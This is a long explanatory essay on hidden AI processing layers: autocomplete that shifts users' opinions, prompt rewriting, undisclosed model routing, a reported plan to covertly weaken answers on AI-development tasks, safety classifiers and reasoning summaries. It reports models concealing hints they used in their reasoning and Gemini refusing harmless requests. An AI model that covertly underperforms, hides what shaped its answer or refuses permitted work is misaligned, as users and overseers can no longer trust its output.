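Smart Compose and similar tools insert only a few words at a time, but those words can influence what the user writes next. Agarwal and colleagues asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a festival and a public figure, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. About half saw grey suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept by pressing Tab.

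The model's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. When Indians wrote about Diwali without suggestions, they often mentioned religious rituals such as the worship of the goddess Laxmi. With suggestions, they wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings, which would suit almost any festival. The average similarity between Indian and American essays, measured with embeddings, rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. A program trained to tell the two groups' leave-request emails apart was right 82.9% of the time when the emails were written without suggestions and 60% when they were written with them. Indian writing moved towards the Americans' natural style more than American writing moved towards the Indians', though both shifts were small.

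Grammar correction can't explain this, because errors fell by a similar amount in both groups. The evidence on what people chose to write about is weaker. Three essays by Indians mentioned sushi when suggestions were on and none did when they were off, but only 24 Indians wrote without suggestions, so the difference could be due to chance.

Suggestions can also change opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant set up to favour one side. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and more likely to say afterwards that they held its view.

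*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, which tested whether arguments alone would have the same effect. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some saw suggestions that favoured the tests, while others read the same arguments as a list before they began. The suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with writing unaided, and had more effect than the list. Opinions shifted even among the 30% or so who accepted no suggestions. In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks beforehand and then wrote about the death penalty, votes for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Their views again moved towards those in the suggestions, and neither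 a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the effect.

The researchers built the bias into these assistants, so the experiments don't show that Gmail's suggestions push anyone towards a political view. They also measured opinions soon after participants finished writing, and the effect may fade. But most participants considered the suggestions balanced, which suggests that users would be slow to notice if a commercial product leaned one way.

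### Speed, clarity and access

People use these tools because they help. In Agarwal's experiment, suggestions cut average writing time by 35% for Indian participants and 30% for Americans. The paper concludes that Americans benefited more because they gained more per accepted suggestion, but the total time saved was statistically similar. Hohenstein and colleagues found that people who had smart replies sent 10.2% more messages a minute. Scientific American notes that many people find checking and rewriting a suggestion slower than writing from scratch, so the time saved probably depends on how much the writer cares about the result.

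In the experiments by Röttger and colleagues, AI rewriting helped most when a writer's own paragraph had made a weak impression. Writers who had seemed among the least confident gained 18 points on the confidence scale, while those who had seemed among the most confident gained fewer than three. The odds that readers would rank a writer as a more fluent English speaker were about four times higher with the AI version. For an immigrant applying for a job, sounding more fluent may matter more than losing some personal style. Some of the Black Americans whom Basoah and colleagues interviewed similarly valued help in sounding professional at work.

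Dyslexic writers may well benefit too, though none of these experiments studied them. A spelling checker that compares words with a dictionary can't catch "form" when the writer meant "from", because both are real words, but a model that uses the whole sentence as context can. For someone who makes many such errors, a tool that fixes them automatically is a reasonable default, and the over-correction that irritates a confident writer may be worth tolerating.

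*Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, describes a randomised trial in which people supporting others in distress expressed more empathy if they received suggestions as they wrote. Those who had struggled most at the start improved most.

### When readers suspect AI

Hohenstein and colleagues had 219 pairs discuss a policy issue by text message, with smart replies randomly made available to some participants. People's guesses about how much their partner used smart replies matched actual use only weakly. Partners who used more smart replies came across as more cooperative and friendlier, probably because the suggestions tend to be cheerful. But the more people *suspected* their partner of using them, the less cooperative and friendly they rated that partner, whether or not the suspicion was right. The second finding is a correlation, so people may also have suspected partners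 they already disliked.

Röttger and colleagues found a similar result in an experiment with money. They gave 802 readers 20 pence per round and let them send some of it to a paragraph's writer. Readers knew that the sum would triple and that the writer could return a share. Those who did not know that AI was involved sent 1.56 pence more to writers of AI-assisted paragraphs. The increase was largest where the AI had most distorted the impression the writer gave.

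Telling readers that AI was used usually lowers their trust. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 people, in which disclosure lowered trust even among those who already suspected AI. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) suggests that this happens because people learn less about a sender's character from a message labelled as AI-assisted. That makes sense for an apology, where finding the words is part of what the other person wants. However, *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) cites a large experiment in which a label made no significant difference.

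Joos and colleagues asked 214 LinkedIn users to rate the trustworthiness of posts without saying that AI had polished some of them. On average, the polishing made no detectable difference to the ratings. When the researchers then asked which posts a person had written unaided, participants were right 49% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The instruction that raised ratings most also told the model to add an idea the author had not had. Readers could not have known this, and an author who posted such a text without reading it closely might not have either.

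### Accused of using AI after using a grammar tool

A teacher or editor who can't tell whether a model wrote a text may turn to detection software, which estimates how likely it is, but detectors make mistakes too. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. The same year, Stanford researchers ran seven detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test before ChatGPT existed. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed more than half of the essays to AI. Detectors have improved since, but even a small error rate matters when they check many texts. If a conference ran a detector that wrongly flags one text in a hundred on 75,000 human-written reviews, it would wrongly flag 750 of them.

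A grammar tool that only fixes errors still removes some of the small irregularities that make a text look like one person's work. If it over-corrects, it may add the formal vocabulary and extra adjectives that Abdulhai and colleagues found in AI-edited essays. A writer can truthfully say "I wrote this" and "I used Grammarly", but the second statement sounds like an admission of using AI to someone who knows that Grammarly now generates text. Many writers don't know which of its functions they used, since the same button may fix a comma or replace a sentence. Rules that require authors to disclose AI use don't resolve this unless they specify whether grammar checkers count.

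The best defence against unexamined changes is an earlier draft, but rewriting tools usually overwrite the old text, and people rarely save a copy before correcting their grammar. A word processor with a version history may have kept one, but an email or web form usually hasn't.

Writers who disclose their use of the tool in advance risk the loss of trust measured in the labelling experiments, while those who don't may look dishonest later. *Are you an AI?* (2026), a study of crisis counselling, found that counsellors who acknowledged a client's suspicion and reassured them had much better outcomes than those who avoided the subject. But counsellors can respond to suspicion during the conversation, whereas a student may first learn of it from a detector's percentage on a marked essay. Second-language writers have the most to lose, because detectors have flagged their unaided English, and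 using tools to make it more fluent can lead to the same accusation.

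## Unseen processing inside AI chatbots

Someone who uses AI to tidy a paragraph can compare the result with the original, but someone who asks a chatbot a question or requests a picture has nothing to compare the result with. Several pieces of software besides the model named on the screen may have affected that result by rewording the request, passing it to another model, discarding a first attempt, or replacing the model's reasoning with a summary. Companies document many of these processing layers, but mostly in pages for developers.

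### Rewritten requests

In October 2023, OpenAI added its image generator DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT. When a user asked for a picture, ChatGPT's language model, GPT-4, rewrote the request as a new and usually longer description, and DALL·E 3 drew the picture from that. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the safety document released with the model, explains that many requests are vague and that added detail makes a more interesting picture. Microsoft sold the same image model to developers with similar rewriting, and its *Prompt transformation* shows the request "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" growing into a paragraph with a sunset, the Space Needle and a snow-covered Mount Rainier.

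The rewriting also enforced OpenAI's rules. GPT-4 removed the names of public figures, described branded products in generic terms, and specified traits such as gender and ethnicity when the user had left them open. OpenAI had found in a trial that the people in DALL·E 3's pictures tended to be white, young and female. Passing on the user's words unchanged would have kept that bias, so there was no neutral option. But OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting could change what a request meant. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes meant to have none, or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things.

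The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* called this stealth moderation because ChatGPT could quietly reword a request that broke the rules by accident. That seems kinder than a refusal, though the user may not learn why the picture differs from what they asked for. OpenAI described the practice in its system card, but its detailed instructions to ChatGPT became public through a leak, which Willison (2023) discusses in *Now add a walrus*.

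Rewriting prompts can also make pictures worse. The Decoder reports that in an experiment with 1,891 people by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, automatic rewriting removed nearly 58% of the advantage that DALL·E 3 had over the previous model when it received people's own words. Rewriting probably does the most harm to people who know exactly what they want, and helps those with only a rough idea.

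In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refused to draw white people, according to Gizmodo (2024). Google paused the image tool, as Morris (2024) reported on 22 February in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained the mistake in a blog post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity, but it hadn't allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests.

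These pictures look like they came from a rewriting layer similar to OpenAI's. But Raghavan spoke only of "tuning", which could also mean a change to the model's training, so the episode isn't firm evidence that Gemini was rewriting requests. It does show why automatic correction is difficult. If software checks only the words, "a Viking" leaves ethnicity as open as "a veterinarian" does, but the user assumes everyone knows the history of the Vikings.

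In 2026 OpenAI's language models still revise image requests automatically. OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation* includes a sample request for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The revised version puts the scarf on the otter and asks for a "warm, heartwarming style". The original could also have meant that the cat had the scarf, so the revision may not match what the person wanted. Developers receive the revised text along with the picture, and can also call OpenAI's image models without going through a language model.

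Google's Imagen service rewrites prompts by default, though developers can turn this off. According to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, the service returns the rewritten prompt only when the original is shorter than 30 words. Developers therefore can't see changes to longer prompts, which usually specify more and so give the rewriter more to get wrong. Until Microsoft retired DALL·E 3 in March 2026, its customers could always see the rewritten prompt but couldn't turn rewriting off. People using an app built on these services see the rewritten prompt only if the app's developer decides to show it.

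### Switching between models

A company with several models can save money by using a router, which is software that sends easy questions to a small, fast model and hard questions to a slower one. OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a router in August 2025, and Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes complaints from people who had lost their preferred models and felt that software they couldn't see was now choosing for them.

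A month later, some subscribers who had chosen the older GPT-4o found that another model was answering them. One wrote on OpenAI's forum, in *Complaints about secretly switching models*, that the screen still showed GPT-4o when GPT-5 had taken over. The subscriber could accept GPT-5 but claimed "the right to know who I'm talking to". *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a user's investigation, dates the discovery to 27 September, when someone posted technical data from ChatGPT on X.

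Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded the following day in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. He said OpenAI was testing a safety system that could pass messages on "sensitive and emotional topics" to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, which would handle them with more care. The system judged each message separately, and the switch was temporary. Turley added that "ChatGPT will tell you which model is active when asked."

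Disclosure on request is of little use to someone who has no reason to ask. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's earlier blog post had described ChatGPT's routing as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", a much narrower category than emotional topics. Subscribers could not turn the system off, according to Samaa TV, and TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that legally sensitive topics could also trigger it.

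OpenAI's reason was serious. A person in crisis may be much better off with a model that handles such conversations carefully, and telling them that software has judged them to be distressed could make things worse. But a small label with the model's name wouldn't reveal that judgement. The switch also caused problems for some of the people it might have been expected to help. The Decoder later described neurodivergent users and people under stress who relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts and found the more cautious responses harder to use.

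OpenAI's programming tool Codex had a similar problem in February 2026. A paying customer noticed that it had become slower and felt different, turned on its logs, and found that GPT-5.2 was answering instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. The customer, who posted the log in *Ask HN* (2026), suspected that OpenAI's automatic checks for cyberattacks were the cause. OpenAI did reroute accounts that these checks had flagged, and its *Cyber Safety* announced that Codex would start showing a message when this happened. Customers could regain access by applying to a programme for trusted users.

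### Answers that Anthropic planned to weaken in secret

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it disclosed in the 319-page system card that the model would deliberately give weaker help with a narrow set of tasks in developing advanced AI, such as building the systems used to train large models. A request about cyberattacks or biology could cause a visible switch to another model, but the safeguards for AI development "will not be visible to the user", according to the passage quoted by Willison (2026).

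The card named three techniques: changing the request, as OpenAI did with DALL·E 3; adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it ran, as in the experiment with tweets in African American English; and adjusting a small part of the model through extra training. With any of them, the user would still get an answer from Fable 5 but could not tell whether the technique had limited the model or the question was hard for it.

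Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share could be much larger within those organisations. If they accounted for 0.1% of traffic, about three in ten of their requests would get a weakened answer.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Anthropic said it was concerned that other developers might build equally risky systems without adequate safeguards. Within about a day, it apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the switches visible.

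Anthropic's explanation, which Willison quotes, describes a real difficulty. People can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden one can target fewer requests and raise fewer false alarms. Secrecy would have spared most customers some inconvenience, but it would have made every customer in the field wonder about their answers. Anthropic has since replaced the passage in its system card and recorded the change in a list of corrections.

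As of late 2026, Claude's apps show a notice when they switch models and label the response with the name of the model that wrote it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that switching is on by default and that if people turn it off, the conversation pauses when a check blocks a message. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a person can set one off without typing anything unusual. Developers who connect their own software to the model through Anthropic's API get a refusal with a reason, and a second model answers only if they have chosen that option.

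### Filters on requests and answers

The switches in Claude begin with a filter, which Anthropic calls a classifier. The company describes classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect when someone asks for help with a restricted task or when the main model starts to produce something harmful. They run on every request to the Fable models and can stop an answer partway through.

A filter can also change an answer without the user seeing that it has. In DALL·E 3, a classifier checked each finished picture for sexual content. If it found any, the system ran the request again and used the classifier to steer the second attempt away from such content. The user received the second picture. OpenAI introduced this because harmless requests sometimes produced suggestive pictures, especially of women. In a test designed to provoke the problem, the rate of such pictures fell to 0.7%.

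Redrawing makes sense partly because such classifiers are often wrong. On one of OpenAI's test sets, the improved version caught 88.1% of the sexual images but also flagged 10.4% of the others. If those rates held in everyday use and 100 out of 10,000 pictures were sexual, the classifier would catch 88 of them and flag about 1,030 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten flagged pictures would be harmless. Blocking all the flagged pictures would annoy many people, but few would mind getting a slightly different picture instead.

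Anthropic made its biology filter for Fable broad because it considered the possible harm from a biological weapon much worse than the inconvenience to researchers. It therefore advises professional biologists not to rely on the Fable models for research or drug development. Biologists who use them anyway can see when a filter has intervened.

Developers generally get more information than ordinary users. Microsoft's image service reported the category and severity of a blocked request, and OpenAI returns an error code when its cybersecurity checks suspend access. A developer's app may still show its users only a vague failure message.

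### Summaries in place of reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. They may try an approach, find a mistake and start again, and this text can be much longer than the answer. Customers of the large American companies usually see a summary of the reasoning or nothing.

In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary. Anthropic asked customers who needed the full text to contact its sales team. As of late 2026, no setting in Anthropic's API returns the full text. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. Newer models omit the summary unless the developer requests it. Customers still pay for all the reasoning, so the amount billed doesn't match the amount they can read.

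Anthropic cites misuse prevention and speed as reasons for not showing a model's full reasoning. The answer starts to appear sooner when the reasoning is left out. "Misuse" probably includes distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another company's output, since Anthropic also has filters against that. The full reasoning would be excellent training material for a competitor, so the company has a trade secret to protect. A summary can also be easier to follow than the full reasoning, which Anthropic reports has become denser and fuller of jargon in its newest models.

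Anthropic says summaries of its models' reasoning preserve the key ideas, but outsiders can hardly check. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), a rare direct comparison of summaries with the original reasoning, reports flaws consistent with a weaker model summarising a stronger one's work. It covers only 33 answers to competition maths problems, too few to show how often summaries mislead. The companies have both versions and could publish a larger comparison without releasing the reasoning itself.

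The full reasoning isn't a complete account of how a model reached its answer either. In 2025 Anthropic slipped hints about the answers, some deliberately wrong, into questions for two models and checked whether their reasoning mentioned them. In one example Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer after receiving a hint but didn't mention the hint in its explanation. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models used a hint while denying they had noticed one. A summary of the reasoning can therefore be accurate and still omit what decided the answer, because the reasoning omitted it too.

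This matters most to people who need a record of why software acted as it did. A developer who looked for the reasoning of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, found only a 600-character encrypted block. In a post titled *Claude Code's "extended thinking" is a summary*, the developer warned others to learn this before promising anyone an audit trail.

### Testing the model and testing the product

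These layers make published safety tests harder to interpret, because a test may cover the model alone or the model with everything around it. OpenAI's automatic tests of DALL·E 3 examined rewritten requests or finished pictures, so they included the rewriting. Its outside testers used both ChatGPT and the API, which had different safeguards and, as the company noted, could give different results. The examples in the system card came from ChatGPT, so they may not show how another company's app built on the same model would behave.

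Testing a model without its safeguards can help show how bad things could get if the safeguards failed. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 without the extra filters, and its *System Card* (2026) identifies which of the two each test used. Their scores can differ widely. In cybersecurity, Mythos 5 scored far ahead of the older Claude Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its filters kept passing the work to that model. A Fable 5 customer who saw only the Mythos 5 score would overestimate how well the product performs.

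Layers can also hide a weakness in the model. Anthropic found that the new model responded less well than its predecessors in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely fixed this on claude.ai by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions its chatbot receives with every conversation. Other companies write their own instructions for the same model, so their customers wouldn't automatically get the fix. Anthropic said it was working on the problem in training for future models, which would help those customers too.

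With ChatGPT's router, a test of the named model could miss the conversations that matter most. Testing GPT-4o on its own with messages from a distressed user would show how GPT-4o responds, but in ChatGPT the router might send those messages to another model. Testing GPT-5 alone wouldn't show how often the router failed to recognise distress.

The measured rate of unnecessary refusals depends on which requests are tested. Anthropic reported that the new model very rarely refused harmless requests in the areas covered by its general usage policy. On its help page, Anthropic tells people who use Fable for routine cybersecurity work to expect frequent switches to another model. Both statements can be true because they concern different kinds of request, but a security engineer who read only the first would have no warning of the switches.

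OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025) similarly separates safety training, which is part of the model, from safety measures in the surrounding product. The product can change much faster than the model. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, blocked biology requests went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic updated the biology filter in August, and by the autumn those requests were going to Opus 5. A test of the whole product from June therefore no longer showed what a biologist would get, even if the screen still displayed the name Fable 5.

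## How the defaults took hold and what changed about authenticity

Retuning a singer's voice and rewording a request to a chatbot have little in common technically, but the same five questions apply to both. The table gives the answers for all eight cases. Excel and the Xerox scanners have separate rows because their histories differ.

| Case | Who switched it on? | Can the people affected see it? | Can they turn it off? | Who keeps the original? | Who found out, and how? |
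|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch correction | Producers and engineers | Listeners notice heavy tuning, rarely gentle tuning | Listeners can't; some singers refused it | Sometimes the studio | Insiders always knew; the public learned from "Believe" and talent shows |
| Autocorrect | Software and phone makers | The sender can, the recipient can't | The sender can | Nobody | Users, usually at once |
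| Excel's date conversion | Microsoft | Yes, if they look at the right cell | Since 2023, on their own computer | Nobody, unless the source file survives | Biologists, who published a warning in 2004 |
| Xerox scanners | Xerox, and customers who chose "normal" quality | No | Only with a patch, from 2013 | Whoever kept the paper | A computer scientist, from one wrong room size |
| Frame merging | Phone makers | Rarely | Partly, in settings or other apps | Usually nobody | Google's engineers published the method; iPhone owners compared phones |
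| Generative zoom | Phone makers, sometimes with the owner's consent | Owners can compare on Pixels; other viewers must check the file's data | The owner can | Google's phones save it | A Reddit user's moon test; Google announced its own version |
| Video after upload | YouTube | Only by comparing copies | Creators can, since late 2025 | The creator, and YouTube for upscaled videos | Viewers and musicians who compared copies |
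| AI rewriting | Usually the writer | The writer can, the reader can't | The writer can | The writer, if a draft survives | Researchers who compared drafts with edits |
| Layers inside chatbots | AI companies | Sometimes, through a notice | Seldom | At most the company | Users who read logs, company documents, a leak |

In almost every row, the processing's mistakes also harm people who did not switch it on. AI rewriting comes closest to an exception because the writer requests the change and sees it, but the reader does neither. The customer usually controls the off switch, which helps the sender of a text message but not the friend whose name autocorrect gets wrong. Off switches have also tended to come late. Excel's switch for date conversion arrived 19 years after the biologists' warning, although YouTube's took less than six months.

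People found most of the errors by comparing the result with something else, such as a copy of the same video on Instagram or a blurred image of the moon whose contents the tester knew. Many Xerox customers probably still had the paper originals, but a clean scan gave them no reason to check them.

### Why the layers became normal

The simplest explanation is that people liked the results. Frame merging fits this explanation best. Google's engineers wanted a merged photo to always be at least as good as an ordinary exposure, and anyone who photographed a dim room could see the benefit. The Xerox scanners fit it worst, because customers liked the small files but didn't want the scanners to change a 65 to an 85.

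People may also like a result only because they haven't noticed what changed. Röttger and colleagues studied why people prefer AI writing. Their writers had already composed their own paragraphs, so convenience can't explain why most preferred the AI's version. On a scale of 0 to 100 for acceptability, the writers gave 80.8 to AI making their writing clearer and 35.0 to AI making their politics seem more extreme. The AI did both, but warning writers about such effects made no reliable difference to what they chose, so the researchers thought ignorance was an unlikely explanation.

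But the warning only described what AI "tends" to do. It did not identify the sentence that made a particular writer sound more extreme, so writers may have assumed their own paragraphs were fine.

Ignorance explains the scanners much better, since even Xerox's support staff had not heard of the problem. It explains autocorrect worst, because nearly everyone knows about autocorrect. People can also know about a layer and stop thinking of it as a layer. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) suggest in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* that writers may come to see the AI in their software as infrastructure, much as Star and Ruhleder's cook sees running water. They did not test this interpretation.

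The lack of a practical way to opt out best explains YouTube's processing in the summer of 2025, when creators were not notified and could not turn it off. It explains AI rewriting least well, because people usually have to request it. When Muse Group (2026), a music software company, surveyed 1,200 users of its products, 23% wanted AI features off by default, 20% wanted the software to ask first, another 20% wanted suggestions only, and 15% accepted automatic changes. These are stated preferences, and research on defaults gives good reason to doubt that the other 85% would all change a setting that was already on.

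Makers can also avoid calling the processing AI, a label that affects people's judgement. *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures*, a 2026 experiment with 817 American adults, found that people rated AI-generated portraits higher in quality than professional photographs of the same subjects, but that telling them AI had made a picture lowered its rating. Autocorrect fits this explanation best, because people kept calling it autocorrect after Apple moved the iPhone keyboard to the type of network behind chatbots. AI rewriting fits worst, since companies sold it as AI and hundreds of millions of people now use AI to draft or refine text.

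YouTube described the processing as "traditional machine learning" only after people had noticed the changes, so that wording can't explain how the processing took hold. It didn't calm people either. MediaPost's *YouTube Alters Creators' Vision Without Permission* reports that some creators called the experiment dishonest and that one said none of her Shorts looked accurate.

None of these explanations covers every case. Makers probably saw little reason to turn the processing off because people liked the results, and some errors lasted for years because people didn't know about them.

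### Whether layers keep growing

Several layers of automatic correction went from fixing errors to adding content. Microsoft's early autocorrect list changed "teh" to "the", and Word can now draft an entire letter. Phone cameras went from combining frames to generating details such as a deer's fur. Masud and colleagues explain that conventional camera processing often changed colours and tones but was not designed to create content, and that manufacturers tend to add the generative steps at the end of the same process. The photographer still presses one button and gets one picture, so nothing in the routine shows when the software started generating content.

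Automatic correction doesn't inevitably expand. Excel's conversion has hardly changed in two decades, and pitch correction still mostly moves notes that somebody sang. Musicians seem to want it to stay that way. Muse Group's *Do Musicians Really Hate AI?* reports that only 18% in the same survey were open to AI helping to compose music from scratch, even with full control over the result.

Companies scaled back some automatic processing after complaints. Xerox removed its pattern matching, Apple chose sharper frames for selfies, and the jaws TikTok had reshaped returned to normal. In each case the company had acknowledged a bug or an "issue". When companies regarded the processing as a feature, they usually responded to complaints by adding a notice or a switch instead. Anthropic kept its limits on AI development work but made them visible. YouTube promised an opt-out for its changes to Shorts,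 then announced automatic upscaling, also with an opt-out, as The Verge reported.

Microsoft's British dictionary is the main exception. The company never called flagging the names a bug, but it stopped flagging most of them after the campaign against the practice.

### Accuracy, authorship and honesty

People who call something inauthentic may mean that it doesn't match what happened (accuracy), that it doesn't come from the person named (authorship), or that it misled somebody (honesty). A work can fail on one of these and pass on the others. Koskie describes how the author Jane Friedman found Amazon selling five AI-generated books under her name in 2023. Those books would have failed on authorship even if every sentence in them had been true, because she hadn't written them. In 2024 the Australian broadcaster Nine News published a picture of the politician Georgie Purcell in which AI had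 exposed her midriff, which was covered in the original photograph. The picture failed on accuracy, and also on honesty because Nine didn't tell viewers about the edit.

The disputes over the scanner, the spreadsheet and the licence plate with the wrong letters were only about accuracy. The argument over Auto-Tune was mainly about authorship, specifically whether the singer or the software had hit the notes. On *The X Factor* it became about honesty, because viewers were judging the singing. Samsung's moon photos were often accurate, with the craters in the right places, so the objection was that buyers thought the lens had captured them. Rhett Shull objected that YouTube had altered his work and that viewers would think he had made the changes. For AI rewriting, the question is whether the words and the opinion still belong to the writer. Subscribers who chose GPT-4o and received GPT-5 had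 a complaint about honesty, even if the answer was good.

Much of the arguing settled nothing because companies answered a different complaint from the one people had made. Samsung's Patrick Chomet told people who felt misled that no picture is real, which is a point about accuracy. YouTube's Rene Ritchie explained what kind of software had changed the videos, but creators wanted to know why nobody had asked them first.

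### How the accepted baseline moved

In the 1990s, Nashville labels hid their vocal tuning because it seemed to show that a singer couldn't sing. By 2026, tuning had become a chore. *AI & Music Tech In 2026* (Inglis, 2026) reports on a survey of almost 1,200 people who make music, most of them professionals with more than ten years' experience. Almost three fifths saw potential for AI to speed up or automate tedious work such as vocal tuning, drum editing and file management. Only 6% would deliberately conceal their use of AI. Sonarworks, which sells an AI vocal tool, commissioned the survey, but only a fifth of respondents felt positive about AI in music. They objected to losing creative control, and they no longer saw tuning as creative work.

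In photography, the change is harder to measure. VSCO's *Photographers + AI* (2026) reports that 83% of the photographers it surveyed use AI, a year after a sharp backlash. VSCO makes a photo app, and its figure includes people who use AI to sort pictures or write to clients, so it doesn't show that photographers accept invented detail. Personal photographs may follow a different standard from news pictures. *I'm happy even though it's not real* (2026) describes a study in which people edited their own photographs with generative AI, then rated how real the results seemed and how emotionally connected they felt to the memory. The realness scale went up to "even more realistic than the original", which makes sense only if the picture is supposed to match a memory.

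Researchers' standards for writing have changed quickly. In a *Nature* poll of 5,000 researchers, about 90% accepted using AI to edit or translate a paper and 65% accepted using it to write all or part of one, according to the World Economic Forum's *Should AI write research papers?* But only 8% said they had used it to write a paper.

### Which edits people accept, and when they want to be told

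People are more comfortable with AI tidying work than making it. In the Reuters Institute's six-country survey for its *Generative AI and news report 2025*, 55% of respondents were comfortable with journalists using generative AI to edit spelling and grammar, and 53% with using it for translation. The share fell to 30% for rewriting an article for different readers, 26% for creating a realistic image where no photograph existed, and 19% for an artificial presenter. The 55% for spelling and grammar is high given that only 62% were comfortable with news made entirely by human journalists.

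In *May (A)I Beautify Your Visualization?* (2026), data visualisation experts rated how acceptable it was for AI to improve the look of a chart, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average was 2.21 for social media posts and 0.96 for research papers. The experts cared a great deal about knowing that AI had been used (3.44) and what it had changed and why (3.37), but less about detailed information on the process (2.42).

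The Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* asked 5,023 adults in June 2025 how they would feel if they liked something and then learned that AI was involved in it. 71% would think less of a candidate whose speech AI had helped to write. The figure was 56% for a news article, 49% for a painting and 38% for a song. People under 30 were much more critical of the song and the painting than people over 65, so familiarity with AI doesn't necessarily bring acceptance.

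Verasight's *Clear labels for AI-generated content have broad support* found that 71% of Americans favoured labels on content that AI had "generated or heavily modified", and 6% opposed them. Most default processing is lighter than that, and people disagree about whether it needs a label. In the focus groups for *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), a few participants thought minor AI edits needed no label because ordinary filters had gone unlabelled for years. Others wanted every AI edit labelled because even a subtle one might change an image's meaning. One participant in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a small interview study, reconsidered exempting routine edits after discussing how people might misuse the exemption.

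Fang and colleagues found that people's views on disclosing AI use also depend on whether they take the reader's or the writer's point of view. They gave 727 people a short description of someone using AI to write, from one of these points of view, and asked whether the writer needed to disclose it. When the AI took the lead, the odds of saying yes were 79.7% lower for people in the writer's position than for those in the reader's. The researchers also varied whether the writer had deliberately steered the AI. Steering lowered the odds of saying yes by about 71% among readers and raised them by about 36% among writers, though the increase could be due to chance. When the writer steered the AI and the other details stayed the same, the two groups almost agreed. The disagreement is therefore largest when the AI leads and the person goes along with it, which is also how most defaults work.

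Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, asked 109 computer scientists to rate 21 uses of AI from 1, where disclosure is never needed, to 5, where it always is. Generating artificial data averaged 4.02 and translating a paper 3.31, while editing for readability was among the lowest rated. Ratings were about half a point higher when humans were little involved. Yet 96.5% of 12,577 disclosure statements in papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, mentioned editing. Authors may use AI for editing most often, but 95 of the submissions contained the same statement, which suggests that some people wrote one only to fill the space.

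### Genuine work under suspicion

As AI processing became common, people began to suspect that AI had made work it hadn't. They are poor at telling the difference. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (Shen, Carrera and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 12,500 participants correctly distinguished AI images from human ones only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Shen and colleagues describe a Chinese community of illustrators and their customers in which someone who suspects an artist of using AI challenges them to a *duidu*, or bet. Both sides may leave money with an intermediary. The artist then draws a new picture on a livestream, to the accuser's specification, and members vote on whether the artist used AI to make the disputed one. Drawing well on camera shows only that the artist could have made the earlier picture by hand. None of the 17 people interviewed described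 a bet that the artist had won, though only three of them had been accused and many of the bets never took place. The community also had no shared definition of AI use, and members disagreed about tracing, reference poses and automated brushes, so an artist could lose over a tool that others considered ordinary.

*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) reports that accusations of using AI have disproportionately affected Black and other nonwhite writers, and newcomers who have yet to develop a recognisable style. *Detecting Musical Deepfakes* (2025) mentions a band that people took for AI because of its computer processing, its AI-made album covers and its lack of live shows. The band published videos of itself at work. Labels may not help much after the fact. In an experiment on news, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues found that labels did little to correct mistaken beliefs about whether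 AI was involved.

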